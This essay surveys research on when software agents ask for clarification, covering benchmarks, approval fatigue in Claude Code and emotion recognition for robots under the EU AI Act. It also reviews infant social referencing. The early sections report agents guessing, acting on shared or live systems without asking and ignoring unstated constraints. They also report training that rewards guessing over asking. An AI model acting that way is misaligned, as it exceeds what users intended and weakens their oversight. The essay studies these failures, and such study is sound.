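*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since measured how often software agents ask when nobody sets a threshold for them. The researchers blurred or removed information about the goal, context or constraints in 48 computer tasks. They tested five models in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools. In three harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with unclear or missing information. In the fourth, they asked in 26.6%.

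Missing constraints caused the most worrying failures. When the instructions left out a constraint, agents finished the task about as often as they did with full instructions (77.5% compared with 77.0%), but they obeyed the constraint in only 4.7% of runs, and no run did both. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would have raised the success rate from zero to only 3.2%, compared with a rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing.

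An agent that doesn't know what to produce can easily tell that it needs to ask, but one that has never heard of a rule may not realize it is missing anything. A person who knows the rule might well wince at the agent's plan, so emotional reactions could help a great deal here. But the agent would have to show the plan to that person even though it had no doubts about it.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old branches of a project, in 2,208 wordings. Agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and harness. They asked more often as it became less clear which object the user meant. But they acted almost as often when the wording put the job on a shared or live system, where a mistake would do more damage (64.0% of runs compared with 65.5%).

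Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch to delete, while danger alone doesn't. Even so, agents often guessed instead of asking. When they acted on the vaguest descriptions, they did the right thing and nothing more only 8.6% of the time.

The same model asked in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another, perhaps because the first gave it an explicit way to ask the user. If so, the model was a little like the 20-month-olds who had to learn that they could ask for help.

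Agents that do ask often ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran 100 simulated office sessions with each of three models. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

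In a separate experiment, the researchers supplied the missing information at fixed points. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries if they got the information a tenth of the way through. The chance fell to 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, about the same as the 40% without the information. Information about which data to use stayed helpful until about halfway. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many questions about goals come too late to help much. The children in the word-learning task also tended to look up late, often with the object already in their hand, but they could easily take a toy back out of the bucket if they had chosen wrong.

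Cosmic, a software vendor, reports Anthropic's finding that, in everyday use, its Claude model asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* likewise reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks more than twice as often as people interrupt it on the most demanding tasks. Cosmic takes this as a sign that the agent recognises its own uncertainty. That may be right, but the figures don't show whether it asked at the right moments, or how many mistakes both it and the user missed.

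### What training rewards

Language models first learn by predicting text, which encourages good calibration, because a model that assigns a 95% probability to a continuation that appears only 60% of the time gets a worse score than one that assigns it 60%. Later training may undo some of this if it rewards only finished tasks. Suppose a guess has a 30% chance of being right, and stopping to ask counts as not finishing. Guessing then gets an average reward of 0.3 and asking gets none, so the model learns to guess. Ji and colleagues think such rewards encourage agents to act when they should ask, but didn't train a model to test this.

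Further training doesn't always make a model ask for help less often. When Ren and colleagues tried a version of their model with extra training in following instructions, it asked for help in 67% of cases, the same rate as the version without it. But it narrowed the options further, leaving an average of 1.86 actions instead of 2.22.

Developers can also train a model to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that learned to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time. The second figure is more informative, since an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a software engineering model trained to choose questions that matter to the task and that users can answer. It performed about as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions,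 compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

Neither result shows that the model's confidence became better calibrated. The model may have just learned which kinds of instruction usually call for a question, and that might not help it with an unfamiliar kind.

### Asking too often

An agent can also ask so often that people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But in a controlled test, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their routine requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. About 17% rejected it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests.

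Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if people get tired of being asked. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a single command, or because plans come up less often.

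Looking at someone's face doesn't avoid this problem, even though the person doesn't have to answer. If a robot pauses and holds up every stack of paper, its owner will soon stop watching. The owner's face may then stay calm whatever the robot is holding, and a robot that takes a calm face for approval will recycle contracts along with flyers.

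## How well emotion can be read, and where the law limits reading it

Even an owner watching closely may look calm while minding a great deal, because people often feel an emotion without showing it. They also scowl and smile for reasons that have nothing to do with anger or happiness. How much a robot can learn from a face depends on how closely expressions match feelings and how well the robot recognises those expressions.

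### How often people look the way they feel

Basic emotion theory holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic expression that people everywhere make and recognise. For example, an angry person lowers the brows and tightens the eyelids and lips, while a happy one raises the cheeks and the corners of the mouth. The theory allows for some variation, partly because people learn display rules, the social norms about when to hide or exaggerate a feeling. Crivelli and Fridlund reject the idea that any facial displays are universal expressions of emotion, but in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* they cite a poll in which 80% of prominent emotion researchers agreed that some are.

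*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) compares the theory with the published evidence. It distinguishes reliability, which is how consistently angry people scowl, from specificity, which is how rarely people scowl when they aren't angry. A robot needs both because it has to infer anger from the scowl.

In a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, people made the expected face in an average of 19% of emotional episodes, with a range of 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35%, but that figure includes people who made only some of the movements of a scowl.

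Researchers know much less about specificity, because most studies didn't report how often people made a face without feeling the matching emotion. The available examples are discouraging. After winning a match, only 8 of 55 judo fighters in one study and 25 of 119 in another gave the smile that is supposed to show real happiness, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes. These smiles depended more on whether the fighters were interacting with an audience than on how happy they said they were.

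As an invented example, suppose a robot looks at its owner 2,000 times, and the owner is angry 100 of those times. If the owner scowls 25% of the time when angry and 5% of the time otherwise, perhaps from concentration, the robot will see 25 angry scowls and 95 others. A scowl therefore raises the probability of anger from 5% to about 21%, which may be reason for the robot to pause but is far from proof. The absence of a scowl lowers the probability only from 5% to 4%, so it is almost no evidence that the owner is content.

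After their earlier meta-analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols reported a lower figure for complete expressions in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). The full expression accompanied the emotion at an average rate of 0.13, or 0.23 when they included partial expressions. The match was closest for disgust and weakest for surprise. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their expected faces.

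A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the effects are up to 1.5 times the average in social psychology and larger than 76% of those in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality psychology. It also argues that the link would have been stronger if the main analyses had not left out experiments that compared the same person in different situations, as well as studies of amusement.

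The two sides mostly apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and expressions are connected, but it means that the strength of a feeling accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the strength of the expression. That is a weak basis for judging what one owner feels from their face on a given evening.

The true link between faces and feelings may be stronger than these studies suggest. Researchers usually determine what participants felt by asking them or by assuming, for example, that a frightening film frightened everyone. Random errors in that measure make faces look less informative than they are. Faces may also carry information that the six standard expressions miss. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers collected 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial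 movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, even though individuals differed enormously.

People also rely on context. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker watching a Porsche back into his Harley. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Viewers also judged the same face differently when they knew the scenario. A home robot has some of this context, such as what it is holding when its owner scowls, and over several months it could learn that this owner scowls when doing crosswords.

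Culture seems to affect spontaneous facial expressions less than one might expect. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 studies and found that expressions were largely alike across cultures, with different patterns of variation for spontaneous and posed faces. For example, Olympic athletes from many countries reacted to victory and defeat in similar ways. But company can change what people show. In one experiment, Japanese students watching stressful films covered their feelings with a smile when a high-status experimenter was in the room, while American students didn't. Barrett and colleagues also found no studies that measured spontaneous expressions in small, remote societies.

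### Faces as tools

Crivelli and Fridlund think it is a mistake to treat faces as expressions of inner states at all. In their view, people use their faces to influence others, and a face hints at what a person will do next, depending on how the other person responds. A scowl works as a warning, whether or not the person feels angry. They point to the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea, who see a threat in the wide-eyed gasping face that Western researchers treat as the standard expression of fear. Trobriand carvings of flying witches have shown this face as a threat for more than a century.

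The visual cliff fits this view fairly well. The mothers were only posing, so the infants who turned back were responding to a display with no matching emotion behind it. A mother might use the same display to keep a child away from a real drop. So a robot could benefit from its owner's expression without learning what the owner feels, provided the expression is meant for the robot.

Implicit feedback is harder to interpret because people aren't directing it at the robot. If people make facial expressions mostly for each other, an owner alone with a robot may show very little, and an owner with company may be smiling at a friend. People reacted visibly to nearly all of the coffee-making robot's errors, but some of them had company and may have been reacting to each other.

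Crivelli and Fridlund's view also suggests that a robot holding a stack of papers needs to know whether its owner is about to object, and has little use for knowing whether the owner feels anger or disgust. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* argues that people who see an expression are likewise more attuned to the behaviour or event it forecasts than to a specific emotion.

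### What machines get right

Tests of machines that read emotion usually measure whether they interpret faces as people do, rather than whether they detect feelings. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) distinguishes correctly identifying what someone feels from interpreting a face. If an actor who isn't angry poses a scowl and everyone calls it anger, the viewers agree with one another but are wrong about what the actor feels. A machine that gives the same answer has learned to interpret faces as the viewers do.

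By that standard, current models do well. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that accept both images and text on 2,500 AI-generated portraits, each rated by four psychology experts for 40 emotions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, pairs of experts reached only 0.20 across all 40 emotions, so the researchers concentrated on the five with the most agreement: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and thankfulness. On these, pairs of experts reached 0.468.

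The models' scores depended on how the researchers asked. When the models wrote out their ratings, their agreement with an individual expert averaged 0.425. When the researchers instead asked a yes-or-no question about each emotion and used the probability the model gave to "yes", the average rose to 0.553. With this method, all eleven models agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did, although only one beat the combined judgment of three experts. A robot's designers could likewise ask a model whether the owner's face expresses anger and use the probability of "yes", rather than ask it to describe the owner's mood.

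The result is also a reason to be wary of earlier low scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than chance with a prompt that required exactly 25 emotions for every face, but reached 0.432 with another prompt. But the advantage of using probabilities may not hold for every kind of image. On photographs of real people posing expressions, it was small and varied from model to model.

Accuracy also varies with the emotion and the quality of the picture. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models exceeded 70% accuracy on easier collections of faces, but even the best reached only about 50% on harder ones. Most models recognised happiness more than 80% of the time, but almost all failed on contempt, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 20%. GPT-5 scored below 25% overall, largely because it couldn't get enough information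 from blurry faces. An agent may well have the same difficulty reading its owner's face from across a dim kitchen.

A newer model does somewhat better at spotting anger. In *EmoS* (2026), a benchmark for following emotions as they unfold, Gemini 3 was right 61% of the time on 800 samples with high-confidence labels. It detected 77% of the angry samples, but a third of the samples it labelled as angry were something else. A version of Qwen 3 with extra training reached 70% overall. It picked up more emotions than Gemini 3 but also produced more false positives. A robot that stops at every sign of anger would face the same trade-off between missing real anger and stopping when no one is angry.

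Body movements and voices bring out a more worrying pattern. Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, compared people with three older Gemini models on short clips. The two newer models in the test gave these results:

| Clips | People | Gemini 2 Pro | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive gestures | 76.0% | 85.4% | 79.6% |
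| Negative gestures | 77.0% | 58.8% | 50.8% |
| Positive voices | 44.9% | 52.9% | 56.8% |
| Negative voices | 45.7% | 43.9% | 42.7% |

People recognised positive and negative emotions about equally well, but both models were better at the positive ones. This bias is a problem for a robot that checks people's reactions mainly to find out whether something is wrong. The models often mistook frightened gestures for ashamed ones and never recognised a gesture that showed someone feeling hurt. There were only 36 gesture clips and 42 voice clips, so some of these mistakes may come from one or two unusual performances. Google has since released newer models, so the bias may have shrunk.

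### Why high scores on posed faces don't carry over

Posed faces are easier to read because of how researchers make and choose them. Dawel and colleagues found that two thirds of the face-perception studies they surveyed from 2000 to 2020 used pictures from four sources. For some of these pictures, researchers told people exactly which muscles to move, and the instructions for disgust included wrinkling the nose and pulling down the lower lip. Researchers then validated the pictures mainly by checking that viewers agreed on the emotion, which favours exaggerated, unmistakable faces. The pictures also leave out tears, blushing and most of the ways people turn their heads and eyes.

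People asked to pose an emotion make the face they think they make when they feel it, which is much closer to the textbook expression than the face they actually make. Barrett and colleagues found a substantial gap between studies of posed faces and studies of spontaneous ones. This limits how much even an excellent reader can detect from faces. If a model recognises 90% of scowls, but angry people scowl only 25% of the time, it will detect about 23% of anger from scowls. Perfect recognition would raise that only to 25%. The model would have to detect the rest from other cues, such as a stiff posture, a sharp word or what has just happened.

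For that reason, recordings of real interactions are a better test. *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents 403 videos of people talking to a small tabletop robot, many of them in homes and student dormitories. Trained annotators marked where the robot had behaved well or badly towards the person. In one video, the person walks out of the room and the robot carries on with its face-recognition routine. Lee and colleagues tested 18 models on tasks such as spotting and explaining the robot's errors. None did well on every task, and the models remained well behind people.

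Some of that gap may come from sampling too few frames. Image-based models received 15 frames spread evenly over each segment, and many vision models process only about one frame per second, so a brief reaction such as a flinch can fall between frames. A robot that holds up a stack of papers and waits for a reaction should therefore record the next few seconds at a higher frame rate.

Accuracy may also differ between groups of people. *Ethics and bias in emotional AI* relies on the Gender Shades study, which found that commercial face-analysis systems classified people's gender less accurately for some combinations of skin tone and gender. Emotion readers often use similar data and the same early stages of processing, so they may well have the same problem. But a system that misclassifies someone's gender doesn't necessarily misread their emotions, so a designer can't use the study to estimate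 how large the gap in reading emotion would be. A robot maker would have to measure missed alarms and false alarms separately for each group, because a robot with 90% overall accuracy could still ignore one household member's alarm and keep stopping needlessly for another.

### Words alone, and simpler questions

A text-only agent has no face or voice to read. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) compared language models' judgments with the emotions that writers themselves had disclosed. Without examples to learn from, the models matched the writers less than 40% of the time. Size alone didn't help, since some models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer did about as well as GPT-4o. This test is harder than most face tests because the correct answers come from the people who had the feelings, not from onlookers.

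Losing faces and voices may matter less than it seems. People identified the emotion in only 45% of Piterman and colleagues' voice clips, and Lee and colleagues' annotators based more of their judgments about the robot on verbal cues than on nonverbal ones. Words can also state the objection, which a grimace can't. "Not that folder" tells an agent more than a perfect reading of the user's frustration would. Text mainly loses the reaction that comes before anyone has decided to object, such as a sharp breath as the agent's plan appears on the screen. If the user types nothing, the agent can't tell whether the user approves or has stepped away.

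Both kinds of agent could gain accuracy by judging only whether a person's reaction is negative. Many of the mistakes in Piterman and colleagues' study confused one negative emotion with another, such as fear with shame or anger with disgust. Those mistakes don't matter to a robot that only has to decide whether to pause. If a model sees 100 angry people and labels 50 of them angry, 30 disgusted, 10 afraid and 10 happy, it names the right emotion for half of them but detects a negative emotion in 90.

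The simpler question loses some information. Fear suggests danger and disgust suggests dirt, and knowing which one a person feels might help the robot decide what to do after it pauses. The simpler question also can't detect feelings that people don't show. "Alarm" can't just mean any negative emotion, because people often smiled at the coffee robot's errors, and a system that treated smiles as reassurance would have missed many of those errors. Designers would do better to test for signs that someone has noticed a problem, including laughter and sudden stillness, than to add up the negative emotions.

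### What EU law permits

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so they can include facial images, voices and movements. The Act's introductory notes exclude physical states such as pain and tiredness. They also exclude detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

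The definition therefore probably excludes a robot that freezes at any loud noise, including shouts, but it probably covers one that treats a frown as disapproval, because disapproval is hard to separate from an emotion or an intention. Calling the output "alarm" instead of "anger" may make the robot more accurate but is unlikely to change its legal status.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It makes no exception for people who consent. The reasons in the Act's notes include the imbalance of power in these settings and serious doubts about the science. The notes list "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as key shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues had used the same three criteria to judge facial expressions five years before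 the Act.

In other settings, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. The provider, usually the manufacturer, will have to manage risks, control the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The new date for standalone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses is 2 December 2027, and the duties haven't changed (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Act's transparency duties weren't delayed. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it.

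EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the EU Council gave the changes final approval in June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents them as helping companies while leaving the law's main provisions in place. But Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls them more cosmetic than real because they mainly bought time.

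### At home, at work and in text

The Act allows a home robot to read its owner's face. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on organisations that use AI, so the owner wouldn't have to put up a notice. The manufacturer would still have its own duties. A company that sends a robot to clean someone's home isn't using it for personal purposes, so it would have to tell the people there that the robot reads their emotions.

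The legal position changes if a cleaner, nanny or carer works in the home, because the home is then that person's workplace. The safest design would then read only the owner's emotions. But the robot would have to tell the owner from everyone else, perhaps by recognising faces, so protecting people's privacy would mean collecting more sensitive data. A button that switches off emotion reading while someone is working there would be a simpler but cruder solution.

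A robot in a warehouse or an office generally can't use its co-workers' expressions to decide what to do with a stack of papers. The safety exception might let it stop a moving arm when a worker looks terrified. But in its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interpreted "safety" narrowly, as protecting life and health but not property, so the exception wouldn't cover saving a contract from the recycling bag. The robot can still respond to a stop button, a raised hand defined by its designers as a command, or the word "no", because it doesn't have to infer how anyone feels. A commercial version of the coffee robot that read students' faces in a European university hallway would probably break the ban too.

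The law restricts text-only agents much less. The Commission's guidelines exclude written words from the ban because they aren't biometric data, though typing rhythm is. An office software agent may therefore treat a typed "wait, what?" as a reason to stop, but it may not infer the same reaction from the user's face on a webcam. A voice assistant at work could use a transcript of what someone said, but could not infer anger from their tone. Workplace agents thus have to rely on words, which often give the reason for an objection but come later than a facial reaction.

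### People who never agreed to be read

Someone who buys a robot can decide to let it watch them, but can't decide this for a visitor. EU data protection law exempts purely personal or household activities, which may cover an owner whose robot processes everything on the device. It doesn't exempt a company that receives the video or uses it to improve its products. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption didn't cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street, so it might not cover the owner of a robot that looks out of the front door.

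If a company relies on consent, people must give it freely, for a specific purpose, and understanding clearly what they are agreeing to, and they must be able to withdraw it. A notice on the door informs visitors about the robot but doesn't show that they agree. Employees can rarely consent freely, because refusing their employer may have consequences for them, and a parent must decide for a young child. Companies can sometimes rely on other legal grounds, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own, but that is hard to show when a robot reads a dinner guest's feelings to decide how to sort papers.

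Consent is also hard to get in practice, because a robot has to see people before it can find out whether they have agreed, and by then it may already have recorded their faces. Its designers can reduce the intrusion by keeping the emotion reader off until the robot is unsure, pointing the camera at the owner, processing the images on the device and deleting them within seconds. A light that comes on whenever the robot is reading a face would let people object or turn away. If a visitor objects, the robot has to do without that person's reactions, even when the visitor is the only one in the room who knows what the papers are.

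## What a reaction is about and whether its source can be trusted

Even if everyone in the room has agreed to let the robot read their faces, and it reads every emotion perfectly, it can still connect an emotion with the wrong object or follow someone whose reaction is a poor guide to what it should do.

### How infants connect an emotion with an object

Most studies of social referencing have measured only how infants behave, according to *Infants’ Temperament and Mothers’, and Fathers’ Depression Predict Infants’ Attention to Objects*. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether an infant has linked the adult's emotion to the object. An infant who hears a shriek and drops the nearest toy may just be startled and not think the shriek was about the toy.

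In *Evidence for referential understanding in the emotions domain*, Moses, Baldwin and colleagues (2001) tested whether 12- and 18-month-olds connect an adult's emotion to the object it is about. In their first experiment, 48 infants encountered a striking new object and an adult's emotional outburst. Cues such as the direction of the adult's gaze sometimes tied the outburst to the object and were sometimes absent. The infants used these cues to decide whether the emotion was about the object, rather than simply pairing the emotion with whatever was in front of them.

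In the second experiment, it was unclear which object the adult meant, so the 32 infants checked the adult's cues. A robot that assumes its owner is gasping at whatever the robot is holding would lack a skill that many one-year-olds seem to have.

The age at which infants acquire this skill is less certain. In *An Examination of Referential and Affect Specificity with Five Emotions in Infancy* (2013), infants watched a televised actress react to one of two objects and then had 30 seconds to play with both. Infants aged 16 to 18 months linked her emotion to the right object, but those aged 12 to 14 months did not. Each group had only 20 infants. Younger infants may also learn more easily from a live adult, although Mumme and Fernald's 12-month-olds did learn from a filmed one.

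A simpler response to gaze and fear appears much earlier. In *Young Infants' Neural Processing of Objects Is Affected by Eye Gaze Direction*, Hoehl, Wiese and Striano (2008) measured the brain activity of 3-month-olds. A response associated with attention was stronger for unfamiliar objects that an adult had looked at with a frightened face. So the adult's fear made the object more interesting to the infants, but they may not have understood that the adult was afraid of it.

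Infants seem to find gaze easier to use than emotion. *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which 14-month-olds had to work out which of two food containers an adult wanted. The infants could predict her choice from where she looked, but not from whether she reacted with pleasure or displeasure.

Knowing what an emotion is about may also help toddlers stay calm. Repacholi and Meltzoff suggest that toddlers may be less likely to catch another person's emotion once they understand its cause.

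### Phones, delays and flinches

If the owner frowns while looking at a phone, the robot can use the owner's gaze to rule out the papers as the cause. But the owner may read a bad message and then look up at the robot and the papers, still frowning about the message. To get this right, the robot has to record what the owner was looking at when the frown began.

Late reactions cause a different mistake. Suppose a home robot sorts a stack of papers every 10 seconds and drops a contract into the recycling bag. If its owner takes about 19 seconds to react, which was the average reaction time to the coffee-making robot's errors, the robot will be holding the second stack after the contract when the owner looks alarmed. The robot may then link the alarm to that stack, save some pizza flyers from it, and leave the contract in the bag.

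The robot can't fix this by subtracting the average delay, because delays vary so much. It would do better to keep a list of everything it did in the last half-minute or so and check the whole list when someone looks alarmed. This works for paper in a bag, which the robot can take out again, but not for paper in a shredder. Before doing anything it can't undo, the robot should hold up the stack and wait for a reaction.

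People also react before anything has gone wrong. An owner may tense up as the robot reaches for a full cup beside a laptop. A robot that connects reactions only with completed actions would look for a fault in its previous action instead.

The owner may even react to something the robot never intended to do. Suppose the robot reaches for the papers to put them on a shelf, but the owner thinks it will put them in the recycling bag and frowns. If the robot concludes that the owner objects to the shelf, it may recycle the papers, which is what the owner was afraid of. To interpret the frown correctly, the robot has to consider what the owner expects to happen as well as what the owner wants.

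### Reasoning backwards from an emotion

*Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) describes how people reason backwards from an emotion to its cause. People assume that an event causes an emotion by satisfying or frustrating someone's desires, and by matching or contradicting their beliefs. If a friend is sad, they may have failed an exam. That is more plausible if the friend is a student, and less plausible if the friend is sobbing hysterically, which suggests something worse.

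Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, combines these two considerations:

P(o | e) ∝ P(e | o) × P(o)

Here o is the event and e is the emotion. The probability of the event given the emotion is proportional to how likely the event is to cause that emotion, multiplied by how likely the event was beforehand. Ong and colleagues tested the rule by showing people how a character felt after a gamble and asking which outcome had occurred. The rule accurately predicted their answers.

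A longer version infers a person's beliefs b and desires d from an expression x and a known outcome o:

P(b, d | x, o) ∝ P(b, d) × Σ P(x | e) × P(e | b, d, o), summed over all emotions e

For each combination of belief and desire, the formula multiplies how plausible the combination was beforehand by how likely it was to produce the expression, allowing for every emotion that could have come in between.

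The robot could use this reasoning when it reaches for the papers to shelve them. The owner frowns at first, then smiles when the papers land on the shelf. The table uses invented numbers and omits the emotions that connect beliefs and desires to expressions. Each of the four combinations of belief and desire starts with a probability of 25%.

| Owner wants to | Owner expects the robot to | Chance of a frown | Probability after the frown | Chance of a smile at the shelf | Probability after the smile |
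|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the papers | Recycle them | 60% | 60% | 70% | 94% |
| Get rid of them | Shelve them | 30% | 30% | 5% | 3% |
| Keep the papers | Shelve them | 5% | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Get rid of them | Recycle them | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

The frown alone raises the probability that the owner wants to keep the papers from 50% to only 65%, because an owner who is sick of the papers might also frown at the thought of shelving them. The smile then raises it to 96%, and the robot can also be fairly sure that the owner had expected it to recycle the papers.

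Children can similarly use a change of expression. In *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, Wu and Schulz (2017) showed five-year-olds how a character felt about an expected outcome and then about the actual one. If her expression stayed positive or stayed negative, the children could tell what she wanted but not consistently what she had believed. A change helped them work out her beliefs too. But in *Children’s ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues found that children of nearly six didn't take a surprised face as a sign that someone had been wrong.

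Adults also find desires easier to infer than beliefs. In one of Wu and colleagues' 2018 experiments, a character puts white powder in a colleague's coffee and then sees the colleague live or die. Participants used the character's reaction to judge whether she had thought the powder was sugar or poison, and whether she had wanted to harm her colleague. Across the experiments, participants consistently inferred what characters wanted. But when a character's action made little sense given her beliefs and desires, participants couldn't infer her beliefs, even after seeing her react to both the expected and the actual outcome.

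A robot is likely to have the same difficulty telling from a relaxed face whether its owner has mistaken a contract for a flyer.

The robot also needs a realistic list of things people want. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models how observers predict 20 emotions, including relief, guilt and envy, in people who face a high-stakes choice in public. The model could match the observers' predictions only if it assumed that people cared about fairness and reputation as well as money. Similarly, an owner may want to throw out a friend's poems and still wince when the robot recycles them in front of the friend. A robot that considers only whether the owner wants the poems would wrongly conclude that the owner wanted to keep them.

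These models predict human judgments very well, with a correlation of at least 0.95 between the model and the participants in Wu and colleagues' 2018 experiments. But like most tests of machines that read faces, these experiments measure agreement with people's judgments, which can be wrong. They also gave participants a short list of possibilities, whereas a robot has no list of everything that might upset its owner. Ong and colleagues consider even determining which causes people have in mind to be a challenge.

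If the robot's list leaves out the phone, the formula will divide all the probability among the wrong causes. The robot can guard against this by including "something else" as a possible cause and looking around when none of the others fits the reaction. Pizza flyers, for example, are unlikely to make anyone look devastated. Ong and colleagues cite evidence that even infants search for a hidden cause when an emotion doesn't fit the visible one.

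### Whom infants look at and whom they follow

Once the robot has identified what a reaction is about, it still has to decide how much that person's reaction should count. Infants usually look more at an unfamiliar experimenter than at their mother, and Ehli and colleagues discuss three possible reasons. Infants may like looking at new people, need longer to understand a stranger's reactions, or think the experimenter knows more about the laboratory and its toys.

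The evidence that infants prefer to look at the adult with more expertise is mixed. They did so when researchers made two adults equally familiar. But in another study, infants looked more at the experimenter than at their more familiar parent, even at home, where the parent should have been the expert. Ehli and colleagues point out that the experimenter was still telling the parent what to do, so the infants may have regarded the experimenter as the expert there too.

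Infants don't always follow the person they look at most. In some experiments, they approached an ambiguous object only after getting information from a parent or a more familiar experimenter. In others, they explored more with a stranger. When an experimenter presented a new toy, infants looked more at both the experimenter and their mother. Ehli and colleagues suggest that infants may want reassurance from someone they know before they trust a better-informed stranger. So designers can't use how long infants look at each adult to decide how much weight a robot should give each person's reaction.

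*I don’t know but I know who to ask* provides clearer evidence that infants care about what adults know. Thirty 12-month-olds met two equally friendly strangers. When the caregiver showed the strangers an object and asked what it was, one named it and the other said she didn't know. The caregiver then put out two new objects and asked for one of them by an invented name, and the adults stayed silent for 15 seconds. The infants looked first at the knowledgeable stranger 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They hadn't preferred to look at her when the strangers were introducing the earlier objects, so they didn't just like her more.

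The infants may have been waiting for her to give the answer rather than asking her for it. The researchers think this is less likely because the infants didn't look at her more as the trials went on.

Infants also respond to whether an adult's information is accurate. The researchers describe an earlier study in which some 16-month-olds met an adult who named objects correctly, while others met one who gave false names. The infants pointed to ask for information selectively, when the adult was informative.

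These experiments concern words, and infants may find it much harder to discover that an adult's fear is unreliable. An infant who knows the word "ball" can tell when an adult calls a ball something else, but one who avoids a harmless stranger because its mother looks frightened never finds out that she was wrong. A robot that puts the papers down whenever its owner winces won't find out when the owner is wrong either, unless it sometimes checks what the papers were.

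### When a parent's emotions mislead

*Exposure to Parents' Negative Emotions as a Developmental Pathway* (Aktar and Bögels, 2017) describes an experiment in which De Rosnay and colleagues trained mothers without anxiety disorders to act socially anxious around a harmless stranger. Only 24 infants took part, aged 12 to 14 months. Each infant watched its mother talk to the stranger, who then gradually approached the infant and picked it up. Infants avoided the stranger more after their mothers had acted anxiously, and the effect was stronger in infants with a fearful temperament.

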